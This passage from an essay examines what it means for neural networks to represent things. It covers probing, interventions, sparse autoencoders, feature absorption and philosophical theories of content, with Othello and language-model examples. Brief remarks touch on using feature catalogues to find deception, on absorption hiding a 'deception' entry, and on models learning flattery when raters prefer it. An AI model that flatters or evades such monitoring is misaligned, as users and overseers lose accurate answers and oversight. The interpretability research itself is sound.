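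To find out whether the model used this information, they edited it. They chose a board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported B′:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's error when B′ is the right answer and α sets the size of each step. They had to repeat this at each successive layer, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board. If the model used the board, its predictions should become the moves that are legal on B′.

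They largely did. The clearest figures come from a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which ran the same test on 1,000 positions. If B′ allowed N legal moves, Nanda and colleagues took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The average was 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method. The edits had worked even when no legal game could produce the edited board, which is hard to explain if the model had only stored common sequences.

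Nanda and colleagues' main finding was about labeling each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white.

| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the board, with an average of 0.02 errors.

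The two sets of labels carry the same information if you know whose turn it is. But black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so a disc's colour is the XOR of its owner and the turn. A linear probe cannot compute XOR, which is why the two-unit network needs a hidden layer. *Linear Latent World Models* argues that ownership is also the more natural concept, because the rules for legal moves refer only to a player's own discs and the opponent's.

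*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes for ownership succeed even on a single-layer model.

So the answer to "does the model represent the board linearly?" went from no to yes without any change to the model. The edits alone could not have shown which concept was better, because on any given move, changing a disc's colour and changing its owner are the same edit. "Mine" fits better because one fixed direction works on every move, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse each turn.

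Nanda and colleagues also found that the board does not fully explain the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had the board right. They suspect that simpler rules suffice late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. The model also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Removing that information for a flipped disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so it too affects the predictions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to a range of other language models, using new probing methods, and concluded that they also learn the board layout.

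### Interventions in large language models

A large language model has no rulebook listing the variables to look for, but similar swaps are possible. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and they found internal components that seemed to stand for Texas, an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they suppressed these components and activated the corresponding ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention on a two-step algorithm that finds the state and then its capital. It is better evidence than a probe for "Texas" would be, because the answer changed to the one the algorithm would give for California.

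The Golden Gate Bridge component from 2024 might have been detecting bridges or famous landmarks in general, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked that it responded to images of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and that it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present. They then set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, and the model said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked about its physical form.

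Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the component is a lever that the model actively exploits, which seems too strong a conclusion from this one experiment. They cite a standard that requires a representation to also help explain successful performance, but this intervention produced a mistake, at an activation level that never occurs in normal use. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the component when someone forces it that high. To find out what the component does in ordinary conversation, researchers could suppress it when it is active at normal levels and test whether the model gets worse at questions about the bridge.

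### How interventions can mislead

Even a perfect score on an interchange test can come from a part of the state that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), and we can reproduce the effect by adding two units to the two-unit network:

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with output weight 0

h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), with output weight −4

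The unit h3 has the same values as AND but is disconnected from the output. The unit h4 is connected but dormant, because it is 0 for all four inputs. Neither contributes to the network's answers. If we swap the state along the direction that mixes h3 and h4 equally, with (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, both units rise by 1/2 because the source has a larger h3. Raising h3 has no effect, but raising h4 lowers the output by 2, from 1 to −1. For every pair of inputs, this swap changes the output exactly as swapping h2 does. Distributed alignment search could therefore find this direction and report 100% accuracy for AND, although the network computes its answers with h2.

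Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in real language models, in tasks that involved recalling facts or working out which person in a sentence receives something. They proposed checking for the problem by removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In our example, only h4 remains. Since h4 is 0 in both runs, the swap now does nothing, which shows that the original effect depended on the disconnected part.

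Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They also argued that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. These objections may well mean that the problem arises less often, but it is still possible. Even when a direction has high accuracy, we still need to check that each of its parts both varies and matters in ordinary runs.

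Interventions can also push a network into states it never reaches on its own. Harding notes that an unusual state may cause strange behaviour, and that the strangeness can build up over later layers. Patching in a whole state from another run avoids this problem at that layer, but swapping only part of a state does not. When we swapped h2 in the two-unit network, we created the state (1, 1), which no input produces, and an output of −1, which is not a value of XOR. Baker and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in biology. Frogs reportedly hunt cardboard cutouts that have the shape and movement of worms, which suggests that those features guide them. The inference fails if frogs handle the cutouts by a different mechanism from the one they use for worms.

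Unusual states can also be informative. An algorithm specifies an output even for combinations of values that never occur together, and a network that only mimics the algorithm on familiar inputs needn't produce that output. This is why the results on impossible Othello boards support Li and colleagues' conclusion. The worry about unusual states is more serious when an intervention shows only that the output changes, because many kinds of damage would change it. Damage is much less likely to produce a specific new answer that was predicted in advance.

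Showing that a network uses a state also doesn't settle what the state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of a part of the frog's brain that responds to small, dark, moving spots and controls the frog's attempts to catch prey. Biologists have known this for decades but still disagree about what the activity there represents.

### What an intervention result licenses

Joshi and colleagues, who object to inferring representation from a probe, are almost as strict about interventions. Suppose we change the state of one layer and the model refuses more requests. On their account, we may conclude only that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions we tested, not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). We also can't infer from an average effect what would have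 happened on one particular prompt. For that, we would need a model of the network that specifies what stays fixed when we change the layer.

They distinguish sufficient causes from necessary ones. If patching a set of components changes the behaviour, those components are enough to shift it, but other pathways may be able to do the same. A practical improvement is to restore the components in a disrupted run and also disrupt them in a normal run. Even then, showing that no other mechanism exists takes further work.

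Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations and the model becomes, say, more polite. This shows that the direction can be used to control politeness. Claiming that the model *represents* politeness goes further, because it means that the direction corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. For this claim, they would want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of data and affects little else. Ideally, the direction would also be part of a causal abstraction that includes the model's other computations.

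A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, though this figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". The study describes these as potential gaps that reflect unsettled terminology rather than unreliable results.

The distinction matters in the Othello experiments. Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions from late in the game, when the model often computes the legal moves before the board state. The edits still worked, with only 0.112 errors on average. The model can evidently use its board state at that stage, but it may have another way of finding the moves.

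## Third view: representations are the network's own basic units

Both views so far start from a property that a researcher has named, such as OR or the colour of an Othello disc, and ask whether the network carries or uses it. The third view starts from the network. Its holders, whom we can call realists, think that a trained network already has its own basic units, which they call features, and that the researcher's task is to discover them rather than choose them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) refers to "ground truth network features", a phrase that Williams and colleagues quote as an example of this attitude.

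*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the idea is attractive. Features seem to be "fundamental abstractions for reasoning about the data", and the same ones appear in many models. They also seem to have natural boundaries. "Cat" and "car" are two features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of them.

The Othello experiments support this view. Linear probes do much better when the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" than when they are labelled black and white, which would be odd if features were only a matter of choice.

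### More features than dimensions

The simplest realist proposal would be that each unit is a feature. Some units in image networks do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many respond to several unrelated things, and in language models clean units seem to be rare. Elhage and colleagues therefore propose that features are directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If feature i is present with strength f_i and has direction w_i, the activations are

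h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + …

There are several reasons to expect a network to represent features as directions in its activations. Most of its computation is multiplying by weights and adding, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. The network would need more layers to read a feature stored in a more complicated way. In some layers, nothing makes single units special, because we could rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's behavior. Applying ReLU to each unit separately breaks this symmetry and may encourage features to line up with units.

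In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can all be perpendicular to each other. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d, so a network could store many more features than it has units, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

We can fit three features into two dimensions by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart:

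w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, we take the dot product of its direction with the activations and apply ReLU.

| Features present | Activations | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered exactly, because its interference with the others is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. If each feature is present independently 5% of the time, at most one is present on 99.3% of inputs, so errors are rare. If each is present half the time, the scheme fails on half of the inputs. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are usually absent.

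Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far this generalises to real networks.

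### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store features in superposition, inspecting its units won't reveal them. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes a code, c = ReLU(E h), with one number for each dictionary entry, and then reconstructs the activations as D c, where the columns of D are the directions. In a version given by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, training chooses E and D to minimise the total, over many activations, of

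‖h − D c‖² + λ ‖c‖₀.

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second is λ times the number of nonzero entries in the code, so it penalises using more of them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly by using the original units and their negatives as its dictionary, and we would learn nothing. Training can't reduce a count by following its gradient, which is zero wherever it is defined, so researchers replace the count with something smoother, such as the sum of the code's values, or keep only the k largest values.

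Researchers don't have to list concepts in advance, as they do with a probe or with methods that start from a given vocabulary, such as the Jacobian lens. They name each entry afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. But the two terms of the objective, reconstruction and sparsity, don't measure what the rest of the network does with the activations. Calling the resulting directions the network's own features therefore requires a further assumption.

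### A weak claim and a strong one

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) follows Smith (2024) in distinguishing two versions of the hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all the features they use this way.

Many studies support the weak claim. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for sentiment, political perspective, the latitude and longitude of places, and much else. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites work by Beaglehole and colleagues that extracted linear subspaces for more than 500 concepts. But success with one concept doesn't guarantee success with another. In two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their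 chief executives. The linear relations were those whose two terms often appeared together in the training data.

The weak claim is also almost impossible to refute. If a concept has no direction, defenders of the claim can say that the concept wasn't one of the "some" it covers. Lee and colleagues doubt that such a claim should be called a hypothesis.

The strong claim could more easily be false, and much of the hope for sparse autoencoders depends on a still stronger one, the strong feature hypothesis. It adds that each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand without studying the rest of the network. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and someone worried about deception could look for it in the catalogue. Whether a network computes with directions is independent of whether people can understand them. For example,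 a model that predicts how proteins fold might compute entirely with directions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that some of these could stand for chemical structures that nobody yet understands.

### Splitting and absorption

One difficulty is that the units found depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics where a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting, and it is one way dictionaries of the same network can differ. Splitting isn't necessarily a fault. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with separate entries for words starting with "L" and with "l", and pointed out that either a joint entry or a pair may be more useful, depending on the purpose. That is reasonable, but it is awkward for a realist because the purpose is the researcher's.

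Their main finding is worse for the method. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, one dictionary had an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is at most 1, was 0.81. Yet it stayed off for the word "short", even though the model could still spell the word and a linear probe could still detect the S. The dictionary had a separate entry for "short", whose alignment with the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth of the main entry's. This entry activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Turning it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When the experimenters first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry, turning it off no longer had a significant effect.

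Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and we can reproduce it in the two-unit network. Its hidden states are (0, 0), (1, 0) twice, and (2, 1). Each of the following dictionaries reconstructs all of them perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | What the entries track | Average number of entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Number of ones, AND | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | OR, AND | 1 |
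| (1, 0) and (2, 1) | XOR, AND | 0.75 |

The third scores best on the objective because it needs only one entry for the input (1, 1). OR is true whenever AND is, just as every occurrence of "short" is a word starting with S. The autoencoder can therefore add OR's direction to AND's, which gives (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and switch the first entry off for that input. Someone who inspected the first entry only on the other three inputs would label it OR, and would be wrong about (1, 1).

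The choice of dictionary also changes what the AND entry seems to do. Deleting it on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2 with the first dictionary and from 0 to 1 with the second, but has no effect with the third. A realist could reply that the network's structure determines which dictionary is right, because the network applies ReLU to h1 and h2 separately, which makes those two units special. By that criterion, OR is not one of the network's representations, and the realist has to admit that the sparsest description was not the right one.

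To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four known features, each with its own direction in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, a four-entry autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, its entry absorbed the more general feature. They proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this set-up. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more often in the wider and sparser ones. Their measure relies on hand-picked thresholds and doesn't work in the later layers, though they think it underestimates the problem.

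None of this refutes the strong claim, since the autoencoder missed a feature in the artificial test even though every feature there was a direction. But absorption undermines the inference from what the autoencoder finds to what the network has. It also makes an entry labelled "deception" less reassuring, because the entry could stay off in the very cases that a narrower entry had absorbed.

### Circles and curves

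Concepts that don't fit on a line provide more direct evidence against the strong claim. Engels, Michaud and colleagues asked when a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler features. They call it reducible if we can rotate and shift it so that it separates into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, such as one for each breed of dog. Otherwise, they call it irreducible.

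To find irreducible features, they grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in the right order, and so did the months. We can write the position of day number α, counting Monday as 0, as

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

Neither coordinate is very useful alone. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so the second is needed to distinguish them. The coordinates also aren't independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

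Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of that layer's state for the day to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. Moving the point to positions that no weekday occupies suggested that the model determines the day from the point's angle. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 weekday questions right, so a model that has a circle may not be able to use it.

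One detail favours realism, because a structure found without labels worked better when moved to another layer than one fitted to labels. The experimenters found the circle in layer 8 of Mistral in two ways, by fitting a probe to the weekday labels and by grouping dictionary entries to find a plane. They measured success by the score of the old answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number is better. In layer 8, the probe scored −2.58 and the plane −2.01. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the plane scored −2.32 and the probe 0.03.

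*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives a more elaborate example. To predict line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has seen since the last break, although it receives text in chunks rather than single characters. The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

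When the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. The curve does not lie along a single direction, even though a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A single direction would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough, and a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful. When the team swapped in the average for a different count, within those six dimensions alone, the model changed where it broke the line. Removing the subspace substantially damaged the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

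The dictionary for this model had ten entries that responded to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. Together they reconstructed the curve closely, with small kinks. Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe the entries and the curve as two views of the same object. But they think cutting the curve into entries imposes a "complexity tax", because a simple operation on the curve, such as rotating it to compare the count with the line width, becomes many interactions between entries.

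These results refute the claim that every feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues replace it with the hypothesis that activations are sums of many sparse, irreducible features, each with its own small subspace. This is still realism, and they describe their aim as finding the "ground truth" variables of language models. They accept that their tests allow for degrees of irreducibility, that they found few interpretable examples, and that their theory may not be the best description. Csordás and colleagues found a harder case when they trained small recurrent networks on sequences. Some features were arranged like the layers of an onion, which no linear subspace contains. Their networks were synthetic, so we don't know whether language models do anything similar.

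### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

If activations were only sums of sparse features, a large enough dictionary should eventually account for nearly all of them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part that dictionaries fail to reconstruct in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activations predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in this part, depending on the dictionary. They think the predictable portion includes features the dictionary hasn't learned yet.

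The unpredictable part is the problem because it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionary grew, provided the number of entries in use stayed the same. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary won't remove it. When the experimenters replaced the activations with their reconstructions, the model predicted text less well, and the unpredictable part accounted for its proportional share of that decline.

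There are at least two explanations. The activations might contain something other than sparse features, or the autoencoder might be choosing the wrong dictionary entries. Engels and colleagues tested the second by searching for better entries for each activation separately, and the unpredictable part shrank very slightly. Using the output of dictionaries from earlier parts of the network reduced it more. So better methods can explain some of the remainder, but nobody has shown that they can explain all of it.

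### Where the debate stands in 2026

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) probably reports the most awkward result for users of sparse autoencoders. The paper tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, the paper compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values.

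| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores show that a dictionary can pass the usual tests without having found any features. Much of the realists' evidence consists of dictionaries passing those tests. The scores don't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless or that networks lack features.

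Realists have some good replies. They can treat absorption as a defect of the instrument and repair it. Chanin and colleagues suggest using autoencoders that allow for hierarchies, or inferring which features contain which from the pattern absorption leaves, though they had not tested either idea. Gurnee and colleagues want dictionary methods that discover curves and other shapes without supervision. They also report that their early attempts at probing and patching made little progress because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. The dictionary helped them correct their search, even though it was not their final description.

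This seems to me to be about as far as the evidence goes.

Sparse autoencoders are useful for suggesting what to look for, and interventions can then confirm some of the suggestions, but that doesn't make the entries a list of the network's true parts. Joshi and colleagues similarly hold that a trained autoencoder gives a sparse set of directions that reconstructs its training data well, but doesn't establish that these directions correspond to a unique set of concepts. They also describe a shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results rather than by whether they explain the model's behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for language models of the usual design, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well.

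### What "feature" means

Part of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any, and other researchers have added more. The choice of definition affects whether "networks represent their features as directions" is a discovery at all.

| Meaning of "feature" | Where it appears | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Considered by Elhage and colleagues | False: the hidden layer of the two-unit network has no direction for x1 |
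| A property of the input that people can understand | Considered by Elhage and colleagues | Testable, and false for weekdays if each feature gets one direction |
| A property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit | Preferred by Elhage and colleagues | True by definition in the large network, testable in smaller ones |
| A concept or relation that researchers try to measure or change | Lee and colleagues | Testable case by case |
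| A direction in activation space | Bereska and Gavves | True by definition |
| An entry in a learned dictionary | Gurnee and colleagues, in places | True by definition |
| Any subspace of the space under study | Joshi and colleagues | True by definition, once subspaces count as well as directions |

Elhage and colleagues admit that their preferred definition is "slightly circular". Bereska and Gavves present theirs as a hypothesis, but no experiment could count against "features are directions" if it is a definition of "feature". Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming very little. Under their definition, even an untrained network has features, and showing that any of them means something requires further evidence.

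The same problem can arise more gradually. Realists have already moved from units to directions, and then to small subspaces. These moves were reasonable, since each responded to evidence and led to new experiments. But Elhage and colleagues note that we can redescribe some non-linear representations as linear ones with more exotic features. If researchers count every structure that doesn't fit the hypothesis as a new kind of feature, no result can refute it.

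As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a network represents a feature linearly should specify the model, the place in the network, the feature, the data, and how much error to allow. The claim should also state whether a linear function can read the feature or the network uses it. This makes each claim testable, but it requires researchers to name the feature in advance, when realists had hoped to discover the features.

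## Fourth view: content comes from function, structure or interpretation

Researchers who name a feature still need a reason to think the name is right. Suppose a direction in a language model becomes active when the model lies to a user and also when it plays a villain in a story. We could say that the direction represents deception and that its activation during the story is an error. We could also say that it represents "deception or acting", in which case both activations are correct.

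The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same problem about minds in 1987, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* recounts. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and one foggy evening a horse causes it too. We want to say that the person mistook the horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in fog", and the person was right. Nobody could ever be wrong, because anything that caused the state would become part of its content. This is the disjunction problem, which came up earlier with the electrical outlet that looks like a face. A similar problem arises along the path from the dog to the brain. The dog reflects light, which forms an image on the retina, and we need a reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than the light or the image.

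None of the views so far solves this. A probe can show that the state carries information about dogs, but the state also carries information about dogs-or-horses-in-fog. An intervention can show that the state makes the person say "dog", but the state has that effect even when a horse causes it. Harding's test for misrepresentation compares the state with the true labels, which the researcher has to choose. Users of sparse autoencoders usually name an entry after the inputs that activate it, which relies on the idea Fodor attacked.

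Philosophers have proposed that a state's content depends on what the state is for, how it relates to other states, or what we can explain by assigning it that content.

### What the state is for

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie who is refused a mortgage because an AI system has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her this is a credit score, and she asks what makes the number mean that. A diagram of the network doesn't help, since all it shows is about 150,000 weighted connections. The bank then explains that programmers trained the system to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same starting program could have learned to guess people's political affiliation instead.

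Teleosemantics gives this kind of answer for internal states. In the version associated with Ruth Millikan, a state represents what evolution selected it to indicate or to help the organism respond to. If the dog state persisted because it helped our ancestors deal with dogs, its content is "dog". Horses in fog sometimes caused it too, but they don't explain why it persisted, so a dog state caused by a horse is an error. In Fred Dretske's related view, an indicator can also become a representation through learning.

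Nicholas Shea's version, from 2018, is the easiest to apply to AI. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists the three processes that Shea thinks can give a behaviour a function: natural selection, helping an individual organism or system to persist, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the disposition that produced it. Frogs, for example, snap at small black flying things, and they kept this habit because those things were usually flies, which are food. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even though it behaved as frogs normally do.

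Training is a form of learning from feedback, so it can supply functions too. The function depends on the feedback. Most language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. This training strengthens whatever makes the actual next token more probable. If the most likely continuation of a sentence is false, the training does not correct it. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Williams argues that if the raters reject answers because they are false, producing true answers can become part of the model's task.

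He illustrates the difference with a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". The model's answer still succeeds if its task is to predict text, but it now fails if its task is to answer truthfully.

On this account, a direction in a language model represents falsehood if training strengthened it because it marked false statements and this increased the model's reward. We could test this by training another copy of the model with feedback that rewards obedience whether or not the answer is true. If the same direction developed just as strongly, that would count against the claim that truth shaped it in the original. The test would be expensive, and few people outside the developer could run it.

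A further difficulty is that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. In the Kraków example, raters who hadn't heard the news would keep rewarding "Warsaw", so it is unclear whether the model's task is to tell the truth or to say what raters believe. A defender of Shea's approach could compare the raters to the frog. Just as small black things were usually flies, what raters believe is usually true, so the truth helps explain why training rewarded those answers. This reply works less well where raters are reliably wrong. If they tend to prefer flattery, the model may have states whose function is to help it flatter.

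In the two-unit network, training kept h2 because it switches on for the input (1, 1), where the output would otherwise be 2 instead of 0. Its function is to signal that both inputs are 1. In the damaged network, h2 is stuck at 0. A unit that never changes carries no information, so on the first view h2 no longer represents anything. On the functional view, h2 still has its function but fails to perform it whenever both inputs are 1, like a broken fuel gauge. However, we can't tell from the training history whether h2 represents "both inputs are 1" or "the inputs add up to at least 2", because the two were true in exactly the same cases throughout training.

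#### Swampman and the intestines

The best-known objection comes from Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by luck, produces an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy, Swampman, behaves as the original would, but he has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's view his states have no content. The equivalent for AI would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both models, yet on Millikan's view only the trained one would represent anything.

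Shea agrees that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks he would acquire them as he dealt with his surroundings and learned from feedback. The random model is a harder case if its weights stay fixed while people use it. Perhaps it could still acquire functions if people kept it running because its answers were good, since this resembles Shea's second process. Even then, the two identical models would have different contents on the first day. A defender of the view can say that this difference matters for explanation, because the trained model gives good answers as a result of past success and the random one gives them by luck. But the difference doesn't help anyone predict what a model will do next.

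Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) object in *What does it mean to represent?* that functions are too common to determine what counts as a representation. Evolution shaped the intestines to sense food and push it along, but we wouldn't say the intestines represent food or misrepresent a swallowed coin. They suggest that a state represents something only if the system could find out that the state was wrong. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to move and perhaps bite, and can notice when it doesn't.

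They argue that a feed-forward network, which passes activity from input to output without any such check, doesn't meet this standard. Suppose a network has learned to judge age by wrinkles, and someone paints wrinkles on a young face. The network outputs "old", which is not a mistake by its own standard, since the wrinkles are there. As an alternative, they simulated a small circuit with units for "salt" and "sugar". Seeing white grains can activate the "salt" unit. If tasting them then produces no saltiness, error units become active and suppress the "salt" unit.

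A teleosemanticist can reply that function could determine the content of states that already qualify as vehicles on other grounds, such as passing Harding's tests for information and use. The requirement that a system can detect its own errors may also be too strict, since a frog might never discover that it swallowed the wrong thing. Language models might meet this requirement anyway, because a model that writes out its reasoning receives its own words back as input and can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. The two-unit network cannot do this, so by this standard it has no representations.

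### Relations that mirror relations

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Structural theories say that some internal states represent in a similar way. Suppose f pairs each internal state with something in the world, R is a relation between states, and S is a relation between things in the world. The two structures correspond if, for all states a and b,

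R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

R and S can be different kinds of relation. In a rat's hippocampus, each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so connection strength corresponds to nearness. In several models of navigation, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route before the animal moves.

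A structural theorist can say that the dog state represents dogs because of its position among other states. It might be closer to the state for wolves than to the state for horses, just as dogs are more like wolves than like horses. A horse seen in fog may cause the dog state, but that doesn't change the state's position.

The main objection is that correspondences are too easy to find. We could pair a network's states with cities at random, then define S as the relation that holds between two cities whenever R holds between their states. The correspondence would be perfect, but we would learn nothing from it. Even if we allow only natural relations, simple structures match too many things. The three hidden states of the two-unit network, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), correspond to the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in order of size, and also to three stops on a bus route.

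For this reason, most theorists also require the system to exploit the correspondence. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this requirement into two conditions. First, later processing must respond to the relations between states. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something in the world, but no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the system must succeed at its task *because* the relations between its states match relations in the world. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but even if the brain used the distances between its states, their match with the asteroids wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

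The two-unit network seems to fail the first condition. It has only one hidden state for each input, and the output unit never compares that state with another, so the network doesn't use the order we can see in the three states.

#### Can a text-only model represent the world?

Williams asks whether such correspondences could give real-world content to a model that deals only with text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued against this in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the islanders. But it has never encountered a coconut, so it is hard to see how any of its states could be about coconuts.

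Structural theorists have some evidence. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. The match was modest but statistically significant. Other researchers found directions that arrange places by location and events by date. But patterns in text also reflect the world. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, so a model could match the structure of colours merely because it had learned how people use colour words.

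We therefore need to know which correspondence the model uses. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found evidence that processing in language models depends on some relations between states. They extracted the change that a model makes when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to the model's state on other prompts. A state that would have led to "China" now led to "Beijing". The intervention usually moved the right city up the model's ranking, but it often failed to change the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

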